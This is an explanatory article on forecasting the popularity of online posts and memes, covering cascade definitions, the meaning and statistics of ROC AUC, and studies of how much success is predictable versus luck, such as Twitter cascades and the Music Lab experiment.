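# Forecasting the popularity of online content: methods, scoring with ROC AUC, and the difficulty of predicting timing

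## What does it mean to forecast the popularity of something online?

Forecasting the popularity of an online item, such as a post, picture, video or hashtag, means estimating how many views, shares, votes or replies it will have by some later time. Researchers have built models for this since at least 2009, most often with Twitter data, and have applied the same methods to citations of scientific papers. They try to predict how far an item will spread, whether it will become popular again after it has faded, and when.

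### The life of one meme

In *Do Cascades Recur?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2016) traced an image meme, a picture with text over it, that first became popular on Facebook at the end of February 2014. At that time, Facebook's News Feed typically showed a public picture first to the friends and followers of whoever had uploaded it. Some of them shared it with their own friends and followers, some of whom shared it in turn. All the shares of an item, each linked to the share it came from, make up a cascade, which can be drawn as a tree with the upload at the root. The raw record doesn't always show these links correctly, because a user may click on a friend's share and then reshare the picture from the original post. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) therefore used logs of clicks and views to work out the path a picture had taken.

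Daily shares of the February meme rose to a peak and then declined gradually. Researchers call a distinct rise and fall like this a burst, and they use numerical thresholds to decide what counts as one. The meme came back in mid-March and several more times over the following months, with little or no sharing in between. A later burst of the same content after a lull is a recurrence. Some of the recurrences coincided with new uploads of the picture, which Facebook treats as new copies, but at least one old copy began spreading again months after its first burst. A forecaster who followed a single copy would therefore have missed some of the meme's recurrences.

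Any forecast about such a history has to fix two times. The observation window is the early period, or the number of early shares, that the forecaster may see. The horizon is the later time to which the forecast refers. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction*, give the usual formal version. Let |C(t)| be the number of shares by time t, let the window end at t_o, and let the horizon be t_p. The quantity to forecast is then

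ΔP = |C(t_p)| − |C(t_o)|,

the shares still to come. Some studies forecast the total |C(t_p)| instead, which is a gentler task, because the forecaster already holds part of the answer.

Windows and horizons vary widely. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used windows ranging from two minutes on the social network Bluesky to three hours on Reddit's r/Futurology forum. The two-minute window captured 8.7% of the posts and replies that the Bluesky conversations would eventually contain, and the three-hour window captured 16.3% on r/Futurology. The benchmark datasets in *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) pair one hour of observation with a 24-hour horizon for posts on the Chinese microblog service Weibo, and three years of observation with a 20-year horizon for physics papers. Cheng and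 colleagues (2014) counted shares instead of hours, to avoid penalising cascades that grow slowly but keep growing.

A one-day horizon can cover nearly all of an item's initial popularity. For the 7,532 trending Weibo hashtags in *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025), 99.5% of final view counts came within 23.2 hours of posting. But one day is too short to capture a return like that of the Facebook meme. In the 2016 data, the first and second bursts of an image meme were 32 days apart on average, so forecasting recurrence requires a much longer record than forecasting first-day views.

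Popularity can also be measured in several ways. Sahu and colleagues forecast six quantities for each conversation. Three are counts: the number of posts and replies, the number of different people taking part, and the likes or votes on the opening post. The other three describe the shape of the reply tree: its greatest width, the length of its longest chain of replies, and its "structural virality", which is the average distance between any two posts in it. Trees of similar size can have different shapes. Zhou and colleagues show two physics papers with about 200 citing papers each. In one tree, every citing paper attaches directly to the original, as in a broadcast. In the other, many attach to papers that had cited the original. A model that forecasts one of these measures well may forecast another poorly.

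### Three questions and the form of their answers

Forecasting how far an item will spread means predicting a count. Since a few items spread far more than the rest, forecasters usually predict the logarithm of the count, so that being wrong by a factor of two is penalized about equally for small and large posts. They can also set a threshold and predict only whether the item will pass it, which gives a yes-or-no label. Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2022), in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, point out that such a label is of little help to someone who has to rank several items that are all likely to be popular.

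Whether an item will become popular again is inherently a yes-or-no question. The forecaster uses the first burst of popularity to give the item a score or a probability. The item's label later records whether a second burst appeared before observation ended.

The answer to "When will it come back?" is a waiting time, such as the number of days between two bursts. Waiting times are awkward to work with because they exist only for items that return, and if an item hasn't returned yet, we know only that the wait is longer than the time elapsed so far.

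In 2016, Cheng and colleagues studied all three questions using the same Facebook memes, and turned each into a yes-or-no task so that the results could be compared. The tasks were to predict whether a meme would have a second burst and, if it did, whether the size of that burst relative to the first would be above the median ratio of 0.28, and whether the gap between the bursts would be longer than the median of 14 days. They scored the predictions by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.89 for whether a meme would return, 0.78 for the relative size of the return, and 0.58 for its timing. The timing score was low even though the task was an easy version of predicting when a meme will return. An answer of "more than 14 days" covers both a return on day 15 and a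 return after ten months, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could predict the date.

### Why "it will stay small" is a poor forecast

In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. Fewer than 3% of the resulting cascades reached ten retweeting users. Distributions like this have a heavy tail. Nearly all items are tiny, but very large ones are far more common than in a bell curve, and they pull the average well above the typical size. For example, in the r/Gaming conversations that Sahu and colleagues collected, the mean size was about 130 posts and the median was 22.

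A forecaster who predicts fewer than ten shares for every link on Twitter will be right more than 97% of the time without using any data. But the forecast is useless because it misses all the larger cascades, which are the ones editors, advertisers and moderators want to know about. Cheng and colleagues had this problem in mind in 2014 when they called predicting a cascade's final size from its first few shares a "pathological" task.

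Their remedy was to change the question. Take all the cascades that have reached k shares, and ask whether a given one will go on to exceed the median final size of that group. By construction half of them do, so guessing is right half the time. The median has a convenient value. If sizes follow a power law with exponent α, the proportion of these cascades that reach at least size x is (k/x)^(α−1). Setting this equal to one half gives

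x = k · 2^(1/(α−1)),

which is 2k when α is 2. The exponent they fitted to Facebook photos was about 2.1, and the medians in their data did sit at about twice k. The question thus becomes a simple one: will the cascade double?

Whether an item's popularity will double is a sensible question once the item has begun to spread. But the study left out photos with fewer than five reshares, so it does not cover uploads that spread little or not at all. Martin and colleagues object more strongly to studies that randomly draw equal numbers of popular and unpopular items, because the skew is a real feature of the system and a realistic test should preserve it. The doubling question does not distort the sample in that way, but a good score on it is still weak evidence of how easily a forecaster could pick out the rare successes among all new posts.

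### Forecasts before and after the first shares

An advance forecast is made before an item begins to spread. The forecaster can use the content, the time of posting, and any information about the person posting, including how their earlier posts did. An early-observation forecast, which some papers call "peeking", is made after the first shares or views. It is generally much more accurate than an advance forecast, because items that do well early tend to keep doing well. Zhou and colleagues found in all three of their datasets that the correlation between observed and final popularity rose as the observation window lengthened.

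Scores for advance forecasts and early-observation forecasts can't be compared directly to decide which method is better. Most obviously, the two kinds use different information. An advance forecast predicts an item's success from its properties, whereas an early-observation forecast predicts that an item will keep succeeding because it is succeeding now. Martin and colleagues, who draw this contrast, give the example of a film, whose opening weekend is an excellent guide to its total takings but doesn't show how to make a successful film. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) describe the change as one of purpose, from explaining success to detecting it early. The items differ as well, because many early-observation studies require a minimum number of early shares, which removes most of the failures before the test begins.

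Even within one kind of forecast, scores depend heavily on the design of the test. Hofman and colleagues used the February 2015 Twitter data and a single advance model, which forecast a cascade's size from the past performance of the person who started it. They varied only the task, the filtering and the measure. A researcher could correctly have reported that the forecasts were extremely accurate, by computing the AUC on a subset of the data, or that 60% of the variance remained unexplained, by measuring explained variance on the whole set.

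Martin and colleagues' claim that people who talk about prediction generally mean prediction in advance seems too strong. A film studio has to decide what to make before the opening weekend, but a platform watching thousands of cascades has no reason to ignore the shares it has already counted, so it can usefully ask whether a cascade will double in size.

### Who uses the forecasts

Haimovich and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe content moderation as a use for popularity forecasts. They report that users or automatic filters on Facebook flag posts that may be harmful, and some of these posts go into a queue for human reviewers. A platform may order that queue partly by virality, so that reviewers reach the most important posts first. This requires forecasting when a post will get its views as well as how many it will get. Suppose two posts will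 each collect a million views, one by tonight and the other over the next month. A forecast of final size ranks them equally, but a reviewer who gets to them tomorrow can prevent almost none of the first post's views and nearly all of the second's. Haimovich and colleagues therefore built a model that forecasts a post's views up to any chosen time.

Meta, on a page last updated in November 2024, lists three factors that decide what its reviewers see first: the severity of the possible harm, virality, and the likelihood that the post breaks the rules. It defines virality as how quickly people are sharing the content. This measures current sharing, so it forecasts popularity only to the extent that fast sharing now is followed by many views later. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommends in its *draft consolidated version of u2u code* that large or multi-risk services, when setting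 priorities for review, consider how to minimise the number of UK users who encounter a particular illegal item. A service can hardly do that without at least a rough estimate of future views.

Caching, which means storing copies of files close to the people who will want them, is a clearer case of explicit forecasting in routine use. Netflix keeps servers inside or next to the networks of internet providers. Netflix's *Open Connect Overview* describes how the company predicts what its members will watch, and at what time of day, and copies those files to the servers while traffic is low. Each server holds only part of the catalogue, and Netflix's current help page for partners lists changes in popularity among the reasons for the nightly updates. A film need not spread from person to person to be popular, so this kind of forecast doesn't require a cascade.

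Advertisers use forecasts to decide which items to spend money on, and editors and other publishers can use them to plan what to post and how to promote it. Before publication, they rely on forecasts made in advance. Once a campaign is running, they can use early observations to shift spending towards whatever has become popular.

### Families of methods

Zhu and colleagues sort existing methods into four families and add a new one.

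- Feature-based methods describe each item by measurements that a researcher has chosen, such as the poster's follower count or the speed of the first shares, and fit a standard statistical model to them.
- Point-process methods treat shares as events in time and estimate the rate at which further events will arrive; in the self-exciting versions, each share temporarily raises that rate.
- Deep-learning methods train neural networks to extract their own summary of a cascade from its tree and its timestamps.
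- Language-model methods use a large language model either to produce an assessment of the post, which then serves as input to another model, or to forecast popularity directly.
- Tabular foundation models, which Zhu and colleagues brought to the problem in 2026, are neural networks trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, so that they can estimate the outcome for a new row from a table of past cases without further training.

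Zhu and colleagues regard deep learning as the dominant family of methods because of its accuracy. However, published scores are a poor basis for ranking the families, because the studies differ in platform, input, observation window and target. Sahu and colleagues built their benchmark because these differences had made fair comparison impossible.

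## What does a ROC AUC score measure?

Every family of forecasting methods can give each item a score, with a higher score meaning that some event, such as a second burst, is more likely. ROC AUC measures how well the scores separate the items that had the event from those that did not. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection, and AUC for "area under the curve". ROC AUC can also be computed by counting pairs of items, which is usually the easier way to think about it.

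### From scores to a curve

Suppose a forecaster scores eight memes after their first burst. The four memes that later return have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the other four have scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forecaster turns the scores into yes-or-no predictions by choosing a threshold and predicting a return for every meme that scores at or above it.

Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The true-positive rate is the share of returning memes that the forecaster predicted would return. The false-positive rate is the share of non-returning memes that the forecaster wrongly predicted would return. Weather forecasters call these the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. With a threshold of 0.6, our forecaster predicts a return for three of the four returning memes and one of the four non-returning memes, so the true-positive rate is 3/4 and the false-positive rate is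 1/4.

Lowering the threshold can only add predictions that a meme will return, so neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate can fall. The ROC curve plots these two rates against each other at every threshold, starting with one higher than any meme's score.

| Threshold | Meme added | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | returning | 0 | 1/4 |
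| 0.8 | returning | 0 | 2/4 |
| 0.7 | not returning | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.6 | returning | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.5 | not returning | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.4 | returning | 2/4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | not returning | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | not returning | 1 | 1 |

These points form a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right of a graph with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the true-positive rate up the side. Each returning meme adds a step up, and each non-returning meme adds a step to the right. If every returning meme had scored higher than every non-returning meme, the staircase would go straight up and then straight across, and the area under it would be 1. If the scores were unrelated to the outcome, the two rates would tend to rise together along the diagonal, and the area would be about 0.5.

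The area under our staircase consists of four columns, each 1/4 wide, with heights of 1/2, 3/4, 1 and 1. Their areas add up to 13/16, so the AUC is 0.81. An AUC below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score higher than positives. Reversing the order of the scores would turn an AUC of 0.42 into 0.58.

### The same number from pairs

Each column under the staircase corresponds to one non-returning meme, and its height is the share of returning memes that scored higher. Two of the four returning memes scored above 0.7, three scored above 0.5, and all four scored above 0.3 and 0.2. Adding up the columns therefore amounts to counting, among all possible pairs of one returning and one non-returning meme, those in which the returning meme scored higher. Of the 16 pairs, 13 are in the right order. In the other three, the returning meme at 0.6 scored below the non-returning meme at 0.7, and the returning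 meme at 0.4 scored below the non-returning memes at 0.7 and 0.5.

This is why AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one. The argument also works for scores that vary continuously, as in the short proof in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025). Let TPR(t) be the true-positive rate at threshold t, and let f₀(t) be the density of the negative cases' scores, meaning how thickly they cluster around t. Then

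AUC = ∫ TPR(t) f₀(t) dt.

TPR(t) is the chance that a positive case scores above t, and the integral averages this chance over the scores of the negative cases. The distribution of scores in either group can have any shape.

If the two items in a pair have the same score, the pair counts as half right, which is the average result of tossing a coin. On the curve, a tie adds a slanted line in place of a step up and a step across. This convention matters most when scores are coarse. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives the example of a reader who rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Fifty-one of the patients had a disease and 58 did not, which makes 2,958 pairs, and in 310 of these the two scans had the same rating. The AUC was 0.893 with ties counted as half right.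 It would have been 0.84 with ties counted as errors and 0.95 with ties counted as successes.

Hanley and McNeil explained to radiologists a result that psychologists already knew. Green and Swets had shown that in perception experiments where a subject has to say which of two stimuli contains a signal, the share of correct answers equals the area under the ROC curve. Bamber had later connected this area with the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney statistic, which tests whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another.

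An AUC of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of predictions are right. With a threshold of 0.6, our forecaster was right about six memes out of eight, or 75%, and that percentage depends on the threshold. AUC measures how well the forecaster chooses between two memes when exactly one of them is known to return, which is a different task from deciding about a single meme. A forecaster on a real platform rarely gets to make that kind of choice.

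### Changes that leave AUC the same

An AUC can be computed without choosing a threshold, which is convenient because people who use the same forecast may want to act at different thresholds. *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)*, a guide from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, explains that users of seasonal forecasts differ in how sensitive they are to an event such as a cold winter, so they will start preparing at different probabilities. Similarly, a platform with few human reviewers might act only on the posts most likely to spread, while one with many could set a lower threshold.

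*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on numerical methods and machine learning, warns that forecasters with equal AUCs may not be equally useful to a particular person. Suppose a second forecaster ranks a returning meme first, a non-returning one second, the other three returning memes next, and the remaining three last. This ranking also gets 13 of the 16 pairs right, but its ROC curve crosses the first forecaster's, and the AUC doesn't show where. Someone with time to look at only two memes would do better with the first forecaster, whose top two both return. Someone who has to catch all four returning memes would do better with the second, because they would have to look at five memes instead of six.

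AUC also stays the same if we change the scores but keep their order. We could square all eight scores, take their logarithms, or replace them with the ranks 8 to 1, and 13 of the 16 pairs would still be in the right order. Smithson (2023), in *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve (or Mean Ridit)*, lists this property along with robustness to outliers. An extremely high score for one item has no more effect than a score just above the next highest. We can therefore compare a predicted number of shares, a probability and an editor's rating out of ten as forecasts of the same event without converting them to a common scale.

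AUC therefore cannot test calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) demonstrated this in *Performance metrics in machine learning* with 5,000 simulated cases. They made one set of probabilities correct by construction, then created a second set by moving those probabilities towards 0.5 and a third by moving them towards 0 or 1. All three sets had an AUC of 0.825.

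Finally, AUC does not depend on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens. If we replace each of our four non-returning memes with 99 copies that have the same score, only 1% of the memes return. The number of correctly ordered pairs and the total number of pairs both grow 99-fold, from 13 out of 16 to 1,287 out of 1,584, so the AUC stays the same. Baygin and colleagues did the same with 100 positive and 100 negative cases, and the AUC was 0.866 before and after. Precision, the share of predicted returns that turn out to be right, does fall.

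These properties made AUC attractive for comparing forecasters, particularly as a replacement for accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, argued for using it in machine learning, partly because it needs no threshold and does not change with the proportions of the two classes. The Twitter forecaster who predicts fewer than ten shares for every link is more than 97% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5, because every link gets the same score and every pair is a tie. Because AUC does not depend on the base rate, researchers can also test on equal numbers of positive and negative cases without changing the expected AUC, as Cheng and colleagues did in 2016 with returning and non-returning memes.

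However, this holds only if the negative cases in the test resemble those left out. Suppose we add four memes that obviously will not return, each with a score of 0.1, to our original eight. All 16 new pairs are in the right order, so the AUC rises from 13/16 to 29/32, or 0.91, although the forecaster is no better at the difficult cases. The base rate has fallen too, but the AUC rose because the added memes were easier to recognise than the original ones. An AUC from a study of every upload, with its many easy negative cases, is therefore not comparable with one from a study that requires a minimum number of early shares, even if both used data from the same platform.

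### How large is the difference between 0.89 and 0.58?

AUC is easier to interpret if we picture the scores of the two groups as two overlapping bell curves. Assume that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that their averages are d apart. If we draw one score from each group, the difference between them has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

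AUC = Φ(d/√2), and therefore d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, tabulates the conversion for 500 values of AUC. The table below applies it to the three scores from the 2016 Facebook study.

| Question about a meme | AUC | Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Accuracy implied by the bell curves | Accuracy reported |
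|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it return? | 0.89 | 1.73 | 81% | 82% |
| Will the relative size of the second burst be above the median? | 0.78 | 1.09 | 71% | 72% |
| Will the gap between bursts be longer than the median? | 0.58 | 0.29 | 56% | 56% |

When the groups are of equal size, the implied accuracy is Φ(d/2), the share of cases that fall on the correct side of a threshold midway between the two averages. Real scores are unlikely to follow bell curves exactly, but the implied accuracies are within about a percentage point of those Cheng and colleagues reported, so bell curves are a reasonable approximation for these data.

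When the two groups' averages are 1.73 standard deviations apart, about 96% of the higher-scoring group scores above the other group's average. When they are 0.29 apart, about 61% does, compared with 50% if the scores carried no information. At 0.29, the two bell curves mostly overlap, so a single meme's score is very weak evidence of which group it belongs to.

The same increase in AUC reflects a larger improvement in separation when the AUC is already high. An increase from 0.58 to 0.68 means the two groups' average scores are a further 0.38 standard deviations apart, while an increase from 0.89 to 0.99 means they are a further 1.56 apart, about four times as much.

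### Sampling error

An AUC measured on a sample of items will differ somewhat from the AUC that the same scoring method would have on an unlimited supply of similar items. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. Calculating it isn't straightforward, because the pairs are not independent. With 50 positive and 50 negative items, each item appears in 50 of the 2,500 pairs, so one unusual item can affect many pairs.

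Hanley and McNeil give a formula that allows for this. Let θ be the AUC, n₁ the number of positive cases and n₀ the number of negative cases. Then

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀) }.

Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen positive cases both outscore one negative case, and Q₂ is the chance that one positive case outscores two negative cases. Both can be estimated from the data. For planning a study, or when only the AUC has been published, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations

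Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

These are exact if the scores follow negative exponential distributions, but assuming normal or gamma distributions instead changed the standard error little.

For an AUC of 0.58, Q₁ is 0.408, Q₂ is 0.426 and θ² is 0.336. With 50 cases in each class, the standard error is about 0.057. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.47 to 0.69, so we could not distinguish 0.58 from guessing with a study of this size. Wrongly treating the 2,500 pairs as independent would give a standard error of only 0.01, and we would conclude that the forecaster definitely had skill.

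With 10,000 cases in each class, the standard error falls to about 0.004, which puts 0.58 about 20 standard errors above 0.5. The Facebook timing result is based on roughly that many cases. The balanced sample of 40,912 image memes contained about 20,000 that returned, and splitting these at the median gap would put about 10,000 on each side. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the 0.58. The memes' first bursts did contain some information about when they would return, but not much, and the large sample doesn't make the forecasts any more useful.

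Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The size of the rarer class usually limits the precision. If we kept 50 positive cases and increased the negative ones from 50 to 10,000, the standard error at an AUC of 0.58 would fall only from 0.057 to 0.042. Millions of ordinary posts and a few dozen big successes are therefore still a small sample for estimating AUC. The standard error is smaller at high AUCs. With 50 cases in each class, it is about 0.034 at an AUC of 0.89.

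### Comparing two models on the same items

Detecting a difference between two AUCs can take hundreds of cases. Hanley and McNeil calculated that if two methods have true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, and each is tested on its own set of cases, each set needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Testing both models on the same items makes the comparison more precise. An item that is difficult for one model is often difficult for the other, so the two AUCs tend to be too high or too low together, and much of the error cancels in the difference. For example, if each AUC has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013. Treating the two results as independent would give 0.028, and we might miss a real improvement. *Comparing the areas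 under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced the standard test for this situation. The test estimates the correlation from the data and does not assume that the scores follow any particular distribution.

DeLong's test assumes that the items are independent, an assumption that can fail when researchers use cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts and test a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The ten training sets overlap heavily, so the results are not independent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, compared pairs of models built to have the same expected performance. At the 5% significance level, DeLong's test should have found a difference in about 5% of these comparisons.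 It found one in 21% after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and in 77% after 30 rounds. It is safer to train both models first and then apply the test once, to items neither model has seen.

Zeng and colleagues found 1,875 biomedical studies that compared models, and 54% of them did not clearly report a significance test or confidence interval for the comparison. Without either, a reader cannot tell whether a model that leads by 0.01 or 0.02 in AUC would still lead on a new sample of items.

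## How much can be forecast before anyone has shared the item?

Before anyone has shared a post, a forecaster can use only its content, its author's profile and record, the time of posting, and, if it contains a link, the record of any earlier posts of that link by other people. The time matters because more people are online at some hours than at others, and because a topic may be in the news that week.

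Researchers who forecast the size of a cascade can't score themselves directly by AUC, which needs a yes-or-no event. They usually report R², which compares the forecaster's errors with those of someone who predicts the average size every time. If yᵢ is the actual size of cascade i, ŷᵢ is the forecast and ȳ is the average size, then

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

A perfect forecaster has an R² of 1, and one who always predicts the average has an R² of 0. An R² of 0.4 means the forecasts account for 40% of the variance in size.

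### Forecasting from an author's record

Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, tracked 74 million link posts by 1.6 million Twitter users in autumn 2009. Most of the links did not spread, and the average cascade contained 1.14 posts, counting the original. The researchers used data from each user's first month to predict the logarithm of the average size of the cascades that the user started in the second month.

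The researchers used a regression tree, which sorts users into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average for each group. The inputs were the user's follower count, the number of accounts the user followed, the number of tweets, the joining date and several measures of past reposting. The finished tree used only the follower count and the average number of reposts per link by the user's immediate followers. For the top group, users with more than about 1,870 followers and 6.2 such reposts per link, the tree predicted 8.7 additional posts per link.

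Bakshy and colleagues predicted averages for groups of users much more accurately than results for individual users. R² was 0.98 when they compared each group's predicted average with its actual average, but only 0.34 for individuals. Most large cascades came from users with many followers and a good record, but large cascades are so rare that most of these users didn't start one. Bakshy and colleagues therefore advised marketers to spread their money over many users and rely on the average, instead of trying to pick the few who would start large cascades.

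The researchers also tested whether information about content would improve the forecasts. They paid people to rate 1,000 links, chosen to include cascades of every size, and kept 795 after removing spam, broken links and foreign-language pages. Links that people found more interesting, or that gave them more positive feelings, spread further on average. Yet adding the ratings didn't improve the forecasts, which had an R² of 0.31. This was a weak test of content, because the researchers had far fewer links and were now forecasting the spread of single posts, which varies more than a user's average.

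### The 2016 Twitter study

Martin and colleagues returned to the question with a stronger method and more data, 852 million tweets posted by 51 million users in February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last week. They counted retweets until the end of March so that slow cascades had time to finish. The best results came from random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data.

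They described the content of each tweet by its website, subject category, time of posting and spam score. To find finer topics, they used Twitter lists, which are collections of accounts that users create and name. An account on lists called "data" and "science" probably tweets about data science. They sorted users into 100 topics this way, matched the titles of linked pages to the same topics, and checked whether a tweet matched its author's usual topic. They measured an author's past success by the average number of retweets on up to 200 earlier tweets, and a link's past success by the average for up to 200 earlier tweets that contained it.

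| Information given to the model | R² |
|---|---|
| Content and topic | close to 0 |
| Content and the link's past success | well below 0.05 |
| Author's followers, accounts followed, tweet count and account age | nearly 0.2 |
| Author's profile and past success | 0.42 for all tweets, 0.48 for tweets with complete information |
| Everything | little or no higher |

The 183 million tweets with complete information made up about a fifth of the data but received 72% of the retweets. In both sets, the author's past success alone predicted popularity almost as well as all the information combined.

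Content can matter even when measures of it add little to a forecast based on the author's past success, because that success partly reflects the quality of what the author usually posts. If someone is reliably funny, their average number of retweets already includes the effect of their jokes, so content measures can add only what distinguishes today's joke from the usual ones. A topic label captures very little of that difference, but wording captures some. In a 2014 study, listed in a table of earlier results in Martin and colleagues' slides, a method based on wording correctly picked the more successful of two tweets 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

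The increase in R² from 0.34 in 2011 to 0.48 in 2016 isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the two studies forecast different things. Bakshy and colleagues forecast the logarithm of a user's average cascade size, while Martin and colleagues forecast the sizes of individual cascades. Averaging removes much of the variation between posts, so the earlier target was easier in that respect. The R² of 0.31 for single posts is more comparable to the 0.48, but it comes from 795 links deliberately sampled to include large cascades. Both studies found that the author's record was the most useful information and that the content measures they used added little to it.

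### Skill, luck and missing information

Why was more than half the variance left unexplained? Martin and colleagues divide the causes of success into skill and luck, following the investment writer Michael Mauboussin. Skill here covers every stable property of the post and its author, including quality, appeal and suitability for the audience. Luck is all the variation that remains among posts of equal skill. If S is success and q is skill, the share due to luck is

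F = E[Var(S | q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R².

The numerator is the average variance among posts with the same skill, and the denominator is the variance among all posts. Suppose half the authors average 10 retweets per post and half average 30, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Each group's average is 10 away from the overall average of 20, so differences in skill contribute a variance of 100. Luck contributes another 100. A forecaster who knew every author's true average would have an R² of 0.5, and nobody could do better without information about how the luck would turn out.

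The equation holds only for a forecaster who knows q exactly and how it translates into success. For anyone else, 1 − R² also includes the effects of missing information and a faulty model. The 52% of variance that Martin and colleagues left unexplained is therefore an upper estimate of luck in that dataset. They argue that much of it is luck, because adding more information about authors and content to the author's past success barely raised R². But R² would also level off if all the added measures missed the same thing, such as whether a picture is funny. Martin and colleagues accept that better measures or models might raise R² further.

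### How high could a perfect forecaster score?

To separate the effects of luck from those of missing information, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades in an artificial network of 7 million users, with numbers of connections similar to those on Twitter. One user starts each cascade. In every round, the users who have just received the item pass it to each of their neighbours with a fixed probability, and the cascade ends when a round produces no new recipients. The item's quality is its reproduction number, R₀, the expected number of people each recipient passes it to. The researchers ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 values of R₀, or 8 billion in total. Each set of 1,000 had the same starting user and the same quality, so any differences within it came from luck.

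In the first simulations, every item had the same quality, so cascades differed only in who started them and in luck. With R₀ between 0.2 and 0.3, which reproduced the average cascade size on Twitter, a forecaster with perfect knowledge would have an R² of 0.93.

The limit fell quickly when quality varied. With an average R₀ of 0.20 and a standard deviation of only 15% of that average, R² was 0.60, even though the forecaster knew the exact quality of every item. Martin and colleagues think this is probably because more variation produces more highly infectious items, whose cascades are larger and less regular.

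They then made the forecaster's estimates of quality inaccurate. For items with an R₀ of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error grew from 20% to 30% of the true value. This loss applies to a forecaster who trusts each estimate. All the items in this test had the same true quality, so a forecaster who knew that could have ignored the estimates and kept the higher score.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is probably not far above the 0.48 they achieved. The simulation makes this plausible but can't determine whether the limit is nearer 0.9 or 0.5, because that depends on how much real tweets differ in quality and how accurately anyone could judge them, both of which are unknown. The artificial network also lacks close-knit groups of friends, limits on people's attention and an algorithm that decides what they see. The researchers expect a more realistic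 model to give somewhat different limits.

### The same songs in separate worlds

A real post has only one history, so we can't see whether it would do equally well if posted again to the same people. Salganik, Dodds and Watts created several histories for the same songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people visited their music website, Music Lab, most of them from a site popular with American teenagers. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

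The researchers ran two experiments, each with about 7,150 people. In both, the website randomly assigned around 1,400 visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It split the others among eight "worlds" of around 700 people each, where they could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

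Even if visitors didn't influence each other, two groups of 700 would download somewhat different songs by chance. These chance differences could be large, because the eight worlds in the first experiment averaged only about 17 downloads per song. To measure them, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group into two random halves and compared each song's share of downloads between the halves. They then made the same comparison between pairs of worlds. In both experiments, pairs of worlds differed more than the random halves did, and they differed more in the second experiment than in the first. Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group.

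The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Market share varied most between worlds for the best songs, while rank varied most for the songs in the middle.

Here the evidence for luck holds however well anyone can measure content, because the songs were identical in every world and the visitors came from the same population. Knowing more about either could not have told a forecaster which world would favour a given song. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts so often fail to predict hits. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers showed visitors false download counts that reversed the true order of popularity. The false popularity became real over time for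 most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

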